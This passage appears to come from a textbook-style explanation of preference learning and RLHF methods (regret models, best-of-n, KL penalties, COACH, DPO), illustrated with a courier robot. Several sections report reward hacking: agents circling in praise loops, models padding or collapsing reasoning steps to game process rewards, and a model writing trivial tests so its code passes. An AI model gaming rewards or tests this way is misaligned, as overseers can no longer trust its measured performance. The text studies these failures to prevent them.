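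Most learners still assume that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. Both models add up one number per step and put the difference between the totals into the logistic function, so the fitting procedure is the same. But if people judge by regret, the learner fits the advantage under the best policy, which the designer then uses as a reward.

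With a perfect estimate, this mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises the total still takes the best action each time. At the gate, trip A totals −2, trip C −1 and trip B 0, so the robot correctly takes B. The agent can also learn faster, because each score already takes the future into account. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learner needed less practice with the learned function than with the true reward.

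A real estimate may be too high or too low by a constant, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. If the best action in every state scores +0.1 instead of 0, an agent that adds up the scores gains by never finishing. If it scores −0.1, the agent gains by finishing early, even in a task that should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, the mistake changed performance in only 75. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict whether it helped or hurt from whether the agent could gain by going in a circle and whether the task was supposed to end.

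A designer can push the top scores towards 0 by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps. It is simpler for the agent to take the action with the highest advantage in each state, without summing advantages over time, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest.

Knox and colleagues think this happens when developers tune chatbots. The developers train the chatbot to give the reply with the highest score and ignore later turns of the conversation. Ignoring those turns is unjustified if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, because the person who compared the replies has already taken later turns into account.

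### Value mistaken for reward

The mistake can be much worse if the learner infers value instead of advantage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. In a courier version, a robot waits at a depot, where a parcel arrives on average once every 100 steps. To deliver it, the robot spends one step on a muddy doorstep, with a reward of −1, and one step handing over the parcel, with a reward of +100. A robot that delivers every parcel earns about 0.97 per step.

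Suppose the learned function gives the doorstep +5 because the user likes to see the robot about to deliver. Staying on the doorstep scores 5 per step, while delivering parcels scores about 1.03. So the robot stays there with the parcel, and the user loses 1 per step, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, leads to this outcome if the delivery is worth enough and the wait for parcels is long enough.

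They point to a similar case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder that it had to pass to reach a key. They expect trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the rewarding states but can stay indefinitely in states that lead to them.

Advantage avoids this problem because it subtracts the value of the agent's current state, so staying on the doorstep scores below 0. But comparisons between single steps from the same state don't determine whether the learner finds an advantage or a value. At the gate, scores of −10 for trip A and −8 for trip B predict the same answers as −2 and 0, because both pairs differ by 2.

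### Changing the model of the user

The regret model assumes that people know the best policy, at least roughly. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) objects that they may not. In its model, people add up the rewards in a clip and then imagine, with some error, how the policy they are watching would continue after the clip. A person who sees the courier heading for the door can do this without knowing the best route. But people may judge the same clip differently once the policy has improved, so old comparisons can go out of date. The SP3O algorithm collects new comparisons in each round of training.

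*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) had earlier proposed that people choose between clips by adding the rewards in each clip to the rewards they expect to follow it. It showed that an agent can still infer people's goals from these choices, whatever they expect to follow.

### Telling people how to judge

A designer can ask people to judge as the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to work it out, or changed only the wording of the question. In place of the usual "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements of partial return, or which one reflected "better decision-making"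 to encourage judgements of regret.

| Method | Target model | People, treated and control | Answers fitted the model better? | Better learned reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
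| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the number is impractical outside an experiment, because the designer would already need to know the true reward. Training people to calculate regret may have tired them too much to apply it in a new game. Changing the question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" because they wanted people to consider where each path actually ended up, including by luck. Instead, the question significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

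Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. For example, the answers would show that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

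## How does an agent choose actions from a learned utility function?

How the agent should use the user's judgements also depends on what they measure. The agent can simply choose the highest-scoring action if the scores already account for future consequences. If they rate only single steps, it has to estimate their sum over time, which requires a model of the environment, a lot of trial and error, or both.

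### Taking the highest-scoring action

The simplest rule is

action = the a with the highest U(s, a)

An agent can choose the action with the highest utility by evaluating U once for each available action, so a courier robot that can roll in four directions needs four evaluations. TAMER chooses actions this way, which amounts to maximising return with a discount factor of 0.

Choosing the action with the highest U works if U is a value or an advantage. If U is a one-step reward, the first steps of trips A and B have the same U at the gate, so the robot can only guess which trip is better.

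### Looking one step ahead

If the learned function scores states, the agent also needs a transition model, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. With V(s′) as the learned value of the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γ × [the sum of T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) over all next states s′]

After the first step, the rest of trip A is worth −9 to the courier and the rest of trip B is worth −7. Adding −1 for the first step gives the same totals as before, −10 and −8. Suppose ice gives the courier a 10% chance of sliding onto trip A when it aims for B. Aiming for B is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−9) = −8.2, which is still better than −10 for trip A.

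The calculation evaluates V once for every state that each action could lead to. Obtaining the transition model may take more work than these evaluations. A language model doesn't have to learn one, since each of its actions has only one possible next state, but a robot has to learn how its actions change the yard.

### Planning and practice

An agent that has only one-step rewards must work out the values itself. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces it:

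new V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × [the sum of T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

With one address, 500 tiles and four directions, each sweep through the yard takes 2,000 such calculations. After repeated sweeps, the value calculated at the gate includes the penalty for the puddles, and the robot then looks one step ahead as before.

If the agent has no transition model, or there are too many states to go through one by one, it can use reinforcement learning with the learned scores as rewards. This may take thousands of attempts.

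### Picking the best of n answers

A language model cannot score every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt x from the model as it stands and returns

answer = whichever of y₁, …, yₙ has the highest U(x, y)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting policy exactly. If no two answers have the same score, the probability of returning y is

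F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores lower. Suppose a model gives a good answer 10% of the time, a fair one 60% and a bad one 30%. With n = 4, the chance of returning the good answer is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

Each extra sample helps less than the one before. Beirami and colleagues proved that the chosen answer beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same utility function. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. They also showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had been using as the exact Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original model, is an upper bound. The bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the policy stays fairly close to the original model.

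Best-of-n requires no training and no access to the model's weights, so a company can use it on a model it rents. But the system must generate and score n answers for every prompt. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure computation by the number of answers sampled and prove that best-of-n is optimal for win rate if the designer chooses n well and the utility function orders typical pairs of answers correctly most of the time.

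A designer cannot choose n from the scores alone. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems. As n increased, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, which is a case of over-optimisation.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model

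A developer who can change the weights can pay the cost once, during training. The usual objective is to maximise

average U(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy π from it, and β sets the price of moving away. The penalty on a single answer is β times the sum, over its tokens, of log(new probability / starting probability). A token that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore costs β × log 5, or about 1.6β. Developers use the penalty to keep the model's language and existing abilities intact and to limit over-optimisation.

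The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(U(x, y) / β)

The table applies both methods to the three answers above, assuming utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

| Policy | Good answer | Fair answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| Best of 16 | 81% | 19% | almost 0% |
| Penalised training, β = 1 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
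| Penalised training, β = 0.5 | 54% | 43% | 3% |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while penalised training also uses their sizes. Doubling every utility would leave the best-of-n rows unchanged but turn the row for β = 1 into the row for β = 0.5. This matters for a utility function learned from comparisons, because its scale depends partly on how consistent the users were.

In practice, training only approximates this optimum. The developer repeatedly generates answers to many prompts, scores them, computes the starting model's probability for every token, and updates the network. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer per prompt.

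Training can also fail because of how the penalty is estimated and applied. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers instead of learned utilities. When they subtracted the log ratio above from the reward, the penalty pushed the model in the right direction on average, and training was stable. When they put the same ratio directly into the training loss, its push averaged zero, so there was effectively no penalty, and some runs became unstable. A second estimate of the divergence, popular because it is less noisy, made training collapse when they put it in the reward.

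Some developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the starting model with a newer one, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning slows.

### When praise adds up

Planning and reinforcement learning both assume that a higher total reward means better behaviour. That is true of the courier's real rewards, but it may not be true of a user's praise. With the real rewards, every step subtracts at least 1 from the total, so going round in circles always lowers it.

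Suppose the user gives +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step back. A robot that rolls forward and back between two tiles then earns 0.5 per step on average, for ever. The return is

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 50. Delivering the parcel by trip B earns +1 on each of eight steps, worth about 7.7 in total, and then the episode ends, so the robot does better by pacing. The user would have to reward the last step with about 50 to make it worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5, so a reward of about 5 at the door would be enough. With γ = 1, the loop is worth infinitely much, so no finite reward at the door would be enough. Only a short-sighted robot, with γ = 0, behaves as the user intended, because it compares just the +1 for a step forward with the 0 for a step back.

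Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops positive circuits and present evidence that users tend to create them. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Over all the sessions, 69.8% of the feedback was positive. In Knox and Stone's data from Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

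Knox and Stone tested how this affects a far-sighted agent, using models of the ratings that 19 people had given TAMER agents on Mountain Car. Each model served as the reward for a reinforcement learner, and only the discount factor, γ, varied. Each learner trained for 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps. With γ = 1, the car never reached the goal in the final 500 episodes under any of the 19 models. With γ = 0.99, it reached the goal in those episodes under only one.

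For all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, so these learners were not failing to maximise reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with γ = 1, and all five went in circles. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that maximised only the next rating, and they might have rated an agent that also counted later ratings differently.

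### VI-TAMER

Knox and Stone therefore had people train agents that were already using the discount factor under test. The agents ran VI-TAMER, in which TAMER keeps fitting a model of the user's ratings while value iteration keeps recalculating the value of every state from the latest model. The agent then looks one step ahead and takes the best action.

The task was a grid of 30 cells with a shortest path of 19 moves. The agent moved about every 0.8 seconds, and between moves VI-TAMER made 40 sweeps of 30 states and 4 actions, or 4,800 calculations. It adjusted to a change in the ratings within a few moves, so poor behaviour could be attributed to the objective rather than weak planning.

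Forty-two people recruited online each trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents reached the goal five times within 300 moves. In 35 of the 42 learned reward functions (83.3%), at least one loop had a positive total reward. Knox and Stone report the same count in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, so the 86.6% given elsewhere in the later article appears to be a slip.

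Trainers tried to adapt. With γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than punishment, but with γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer with γ = 0.9 noticed that only the punishment key seemed to work. Half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a loop.

A designer could rule out loops by making every rating negative, but the agent would then gain by ending the episode as soon as possible, however it can. If the yard had an open drain nearer than the door, the courier would head for the drain, because falling in would end the episode sooner.

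### Making the task continuing

Knox and Stone instead hid the end of the episode from the agent. Reaching the goal took the agent back to the start, and future praise still counted. The courier then earns +1 for each step of trip B and of the deliveries that follow. With γ = 0.99, these rewards are worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, twice as much as pacing. More generally, if a task never ends and γ is below 1, adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy receives the extra amount at every step forever.

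The researchers repeated the grid experiment this way with 107 people. Success rates were now similar for all discount factors below 1, with the highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from live human ratings. Among the successful agents, those with γ = 0.99 also found the goal more often from unfamiliar cells or after the researchers had blocked the usual path.

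But VI-TAMER can update every state only because the task has so few. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate on the states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone tested a version that planned paths of 40 moves from the agent's current state. On the same continuing task with γ = 0.99, this version first reached the goal after 272 moves on average, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER.

They suspect that praise was again the cause. All values started at 0, and praise raised the values of the cells near the agent while distant cells stayed at 0, so the agent tended to stay where it had already been. The user could not praise the steps near the goal until the agent got there, and the agent had little reason to go there without that praise. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but the agent would then keep doing things the user had just discouraged.

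In a further experiment, the grid also contained a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. VI-TAMER again did best when the task was continuing. When episodes ended at the goal or the pit, the agent with narrower planning succeeded in reaching the goal ten times significantly more often than VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone's explanation is that a weaker planner is less likely to find the loops. Better planning therefore helps only if the agent is maximising the right total.

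### Padding instead of pacing

Language models can exploit the same weakness by writing more steps. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, and ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 2. Adding ten harmless steps that score 0.9 each raises the total to 11, although the bad step is still there.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training on such sums collapsed almost immediately. The sums pushed their model towards writing the introductory thinking steps, which scored well, without going on to solve the problem. They instead gave each solution the score of its worst step, which is 0.2 with or without the padding. Training then reached results comparable to training on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. But some models learned to write only one solution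 step or none, and the best results came from also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

Averaging the scores doesn't reliably fix this either. In this example, the ten extra steps would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.85. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into needless sub-steps when the reward included an average over steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step to get a perfect score.

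### What short sight costs the user

Before these experiments, researchers used low discount factors, from 0 to 0.9, with human ratings. The one exception used 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical use, and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks for research.

The drawback of a short-sighted robot is that the user has to do the planning and judge every kind of step, in effect micromanaging the robot. The learned utility function then contains the user's preferred route but not the reason for it, and the robot cannot discover a better one.

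Some safety researchers want this limitation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent to choose the action with the highest

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must judge each action in advance, without seeing its actual result. The agent then gains nothing from an early action that sets up a trick for later, unless the overseer approves of that action by mistake.

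In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write valid but trivial tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

MONA does not prevent a bad action that looks good by itself, such as flattering the user. It can also rule out good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that leading players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

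## How do methods that learn the policy directly work?

An agent that learns its policy directly uses each piece of feedback to change how likely it is to take each action. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate this change. None of them gives the agent learned scores to add up over time, which is important because adding up such scores is how praise can trap an agent in a loop.

### COACH

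After their virtual dog experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second learned function that estimates how much better each action was than the policy's average. COACH has no second function. It uses the trainer's rating, f, as the estimate of the advantage. After the agent takes action a in state s, COACH changes the policy's parameters, θ:

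new θ = old θ + α × f × [gradient of log π(a | s)]

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the log probability of that action fastest, and α is the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of 0 changes nothing.

Suppose the courier stores one preference number for each trip and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula. It currently takes trip A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. For this policy, the gradient for the trip taken is 1 minus that trip's probability, and the gradient for each other trip is the negative of its probability. The courier takes C and the user presses +1. With α = 1, the preference for C rises by 0.9, and those for A and B fall by 0.8 and 0.1. The new probabilities are 52% for A, 13% for B and 35% for C.

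COACH converges because its average step increases the expected return. Under the starting policy, the value at the gate is −9.7, so the advantages are −0.3 for A, 1.7 for B and 0.7 for C. If the user's ratings equal these advantages, the average change in each preference is the trip's probability times its advantage, which is −0.24 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.07 for C. These numbers are the slopes of the expected return with respect to the three preferences. A theorem by Sutton and colleagues extends this result to tasks with many states. With suitably small steps, the policy therefore settles at a local optimum, where no small change in the parameters would improve it.

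The theorem also holds if the ratings differ from the advantage by any amount, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state. A trainer who adds the same amount of praise to every rating therefore does not change COACH's average update. But the trainer cannot see the policy's probabilities, and has to estimate from the agent's behaviour what counts as better than usual.

COACH skips back a fixed number of steps to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and keeps a running total of past gradients, called an eligibility trace. At each step it multiplies the total by λ, a number below 1, and adds the newest gradient. A rating then updates the parameters using the whole trace. If a robot acts 30 times a second and λ is 0.95, an action from one second earlier counts about a fifth as much as the newest one. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier counts 83% as much.

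### The TurtleBot trial

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer used a games controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4, and COACH used the long trace for +4.

Three of the behaviours were simple: following a pink ball; approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near; and backing away from a near ball but turning away from a distant one. The other two combined simpler lessons. In one, the robot went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. In the other, it drove to the cylinder. To teach this, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball as a lure to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave a +4 to reinforce the whole approach.

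COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time spent checking them. TAMER learned only the three simple ones and tended to forget earlier training. For example, after learning about the cylinder, it lost some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. MacGlashan and colleagues expected TAMER to fail with the lure because it cannot assign credit to a long history of actions.

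They also constructed a case that shows how TAMER forgets. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large rating, and then taught it to move forward. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for staying, and it then moved forward.

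TAMER treats each rating as a target for its prediction, so a positive rating can lower an action's predicted rating. Suppose it predicts a rating of 8 for staying and 4 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying is 7 below the prediction, so with a step size of 0.6 the prediction for staying drops to 3.8, which is lower than the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, any positive rating for staying makes staying more likely.

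The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how both algorithms worked and chose training strategies that suit COACH. The paper reports which behaviours each algorithm learned but gives no success rates. The robot also ran a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly, so the convergence argument does not strictly cover the trial.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced the hand-built image features with a neural network. Their agents learned tasks in the game Minecraft from raw screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Their method, Deep COACH, stores short stretches of behaviour that end in a rating and trains on them repeatedly. Because the policy has changed since the behaviour was recorded, Deep COACH multiplies each stored gradient by the action's current probability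 divided by its probability at the time. An action whose probability has risen from 20% to 60% counts three times as much. The theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its policy, but Arumugam and colleagues had it always take the most probable one, because trainers could not make sense of erratic behaviour.

### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat approval as evidence about which action is right, and ignore how strong it is. Their algorithm, Advise, counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the chance that a label is correct, then

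P(a is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and an approval followed by a disapproval gives 0.5. With C = 0.55, two approvals give only 0.6.

If exactly one action is right, labels for the other actions also affect each action's probability, which is proportional to [C / (1 − C)]^Δ. Suppose C is 0.8 and the courier's counts are −1 for trip A, 2 for trip B and 1 for trip C. The probabilities are then 1%, 79% and 20%. Advise multiplies these by the probabilities the agent has learned from the environment's rewards, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward-based probabilities are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, the combined policy takes B 84% of the time.

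Every approval adds 1 to the count in Advise, so a weak reward cannot make it abandon a correct action. But it goes wrong if approval means "better than usual". If the user approves trip C five times and then B only twice before B becomes routine, as in the earlier example, Advise gives C a probability of 98%. COACH would leave its policy unchanged once the approvals stopped.

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards, on a scale where an agent without a teacher scores 0. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, and the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the actions and got 20% of those labels wrong, Advise scored higher than the best of the other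 methods in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C in these tests. With a real user, the designer would have to estimate C and work out which action each label refers to.

### A probability for every policy

Advise is uncertain about which action is right in each state. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead keep a probability for every possible policy and update it after each comparison. The user sees two short trajectories from the same starting state and says which is closer to the behaviour they want. If the user has policy θ in mind, the model predicts

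P(user picks τ₁ over τ₂) = Φ([distance(τ₂, θ) − distance(τ₁, θ)] / σ)

Here distance(τ, θ) is the average distance between τ and the trajectories that θ would produce, Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, and σ is larger for a less reliable user.

Suppose the courier starts with equal probabilities for three policies: always A, always B and always C. The distance between two trips is the difference in their number of steps, and σ is 4. The user picks trip B over trip A. The probability of this choice is 0.84 if the user wants B, 0.5 if they want C, which is equally far from both, and 0.16 if they want A. After rescaling to sum to 1, the policy probabilities are 56% for always B, 33% for always C and 11% for always A.

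Real policies have continuous parameters, so Wilson and colleagues draw a large sample of policies from the updated distribution and use the most probable one. They also use the sample to choose questions. Under one rule, the agent draws two policies and asks about them only if they behave differently enough. Under another, it picks the question whose answer should change the probabilities most. In tests on four standard control problems, the agent learned effective policies, and choosing questions could be much more efficient than asking at random. However, the answers came from a program that used the same model the agent assumed.

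People may not judge options by how similar they are to the one they want. The model predicts that someone who wants trip B, which has 8 dry steps, would prefer a dry trip of 11 steps to trip A, because the 11-step trip differs from B by only 3 steps and A differs by 4. The courier's user would choose A, because A is worth −10 to them and the 11-step trip is worth −11.

### Direct preference optimisation

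Language model developers needed a direct method that works with billions of parameters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived one, known as DPO, from the penalised objective that developers already used with reward models, average U(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀). The best policy for a prompt x is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(U(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the utility in terms of the best policy:

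U(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for U in the objective also shows why π\* is the best policy. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, only when π equals π\*.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two utilities, and Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The difference is

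d = β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

and the loss is the usual log(1 + exp(−d)). It now contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so the developer can train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model and without generating new answers.

One comparison changes the parameters as follows, where P is the logistic function of d:

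new θ = old θ + α × β × (1 − P) × [gradient of log π(preferred) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

As when fitting a utility function, the factor 1 − P shrinks as d grows. This matters here because the log probability of the rejected answer can fall without limit. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this factor and trained a model simply to raise the preferred answer's log probability and lower the rejected answer's, its summaries of forum posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

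### The implicit reward

A policy trained this way contains a utility function, which anyone with both models can read off:

implicit reward = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The table returns to the model with good, fair and bad answers, after perfect training with β = 1.

| Answer | True utility | Starting model | Trained policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 10% | 27.7% | 1.02 |
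| Fair | 1 | 60% | 61.1% | 0.02 |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 11.2% | −0.98 |

The implicit reward depends on how far training has moved each answer's probability. Each implicit reward is 0.98 below the true utility, so the differences between rewards are exactly right. The policy still gives the fair answer most often because the starting model did.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can express any set of Bradley-Terry preferences, as long as the starting model gives every answer a positive probability and the policy is unrestricted. An answer with zero probability in the starting model would stay at zero, however much the user liked it. Like other scores learned from comparisons, the implicit reward cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts.

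### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, but a robot's user compares clips that pass through many states. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to such tasks by assuming, like Knox and colleagues, that people compare clips by regret instead of reward.

They give the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to −κ log π(a | s) at each step. With this bonus, the advantage under the best policy has a simple form:

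Adv\*(s, a) = κ log π\*(a | s)

The regret model scores a clip by adding up these advantages, so the learner can replace each one with the log probability of the action:

score of a clip = κ × [log π(a₀ | s₀) + γ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …]

The difference between two clips' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the courier, halfway along trip B, rolls forward with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1 at every tile. With κ and γ both 1, a clip with two forward steps scores log 0.81, and a clip with two backward steps scores log 0.01. The predicted chance that the user prefers the forward clip is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.99. If the user does prefer it, training makes both forward steps more likely and both backward steps less likely.

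An agent that learns advantages from comparisons and then adds them up can go wrong if the estimates are all slightly too high or too low. This method's estimates can't all be off in the same direction, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if people follow the regret model and provide unlimited comparisons. They also showed that DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and both clips start in the same state.

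With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a number below 1, such as 0.5. Suppose one policy scores the preferred clip −1 and the rejected clip −3, while another scores them −2 and −4. Both gaps are 2. Halving the rejected clip's score changes the gaps to 0.5 and 0, so training favours the first policy, which is more likely to take the actions in the data.

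With one comparison for every two clips, the method beat earlier ones, including learning a reward function and then using reinforcement learning, on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. With camera images and the same kind of data, it performed about as well as the reward-based method on most tasks. It used a network of 2.1 million parameters and trained for 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for the reward-based method. But the researchers computed all these preferences from regret, which matches the method's assumption about how preferences arise.

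Hejna and colleagues also tested the method with 100 or 500 real human comparisons on each of four simulated walking and hopping tasks. Because there were so few comparisons, they first trained a separate model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, so this version was not purely direct. The method was clearly the best on one task and clearly the worst on another. They suspect that the one person who gave the preferences for the task where it did worst followed a fixed rule instead of judging by regret.

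### When do the two designs have the same optimum?

DPO and the usual route through a reward model minimise the same loss on the comparisons, one over policies and the other over utility functions. They give the same policy under three conditions:

1. Both use the same comparisons, starting model and β.
2. Both find the exact optimum, and the comparisons are enough to determine it.
3. The policies that the network can represent are exactly the best policies for the utility functions that the reward model can represent.

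*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves this for a version without a starting model, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a version with one. The result does not require people to follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that the two policies coincide even if the comparisons come from users who disagree, although the shared policy may then be wrong for everyone.

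The third condition is unnecessary if users follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons are unlimited and cover every answer, the reward model can represent the true utility function, and the policy network can represent the best policy. Both designs then reach that policy. Shi and colleagues also proved that either design can do better than the other if the reward model or the policy network is too limited.

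Suppose the courier's user likes trip C best because it passes the garden. A utility function with one weight for steps and one for wet tiles always puts C halfway between A and B, because C's 6 steps and 1 wet tile are halfway between their counts, so it can never rank C first. A policy with a separate probability for each trip can give C the highest probability.

The opposite happens if the policy is too limited. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the puddles on trip A have dried. The user and the reward model have information about whether they have, but the courier does not. Trip A is worth −4 when dry and −10 when wet, an average of −7.6, so it beats B at −8. A perfect reward model learns both values for A, and the best penalised policy then takes A 60% of the time, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities. The direct learner only fits how often the user prefers A to B. The user prefers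 A 98% of the time when the puddles are dry and 12% when they are wet, or 46% overall, so the direct learner takes B more often than A.

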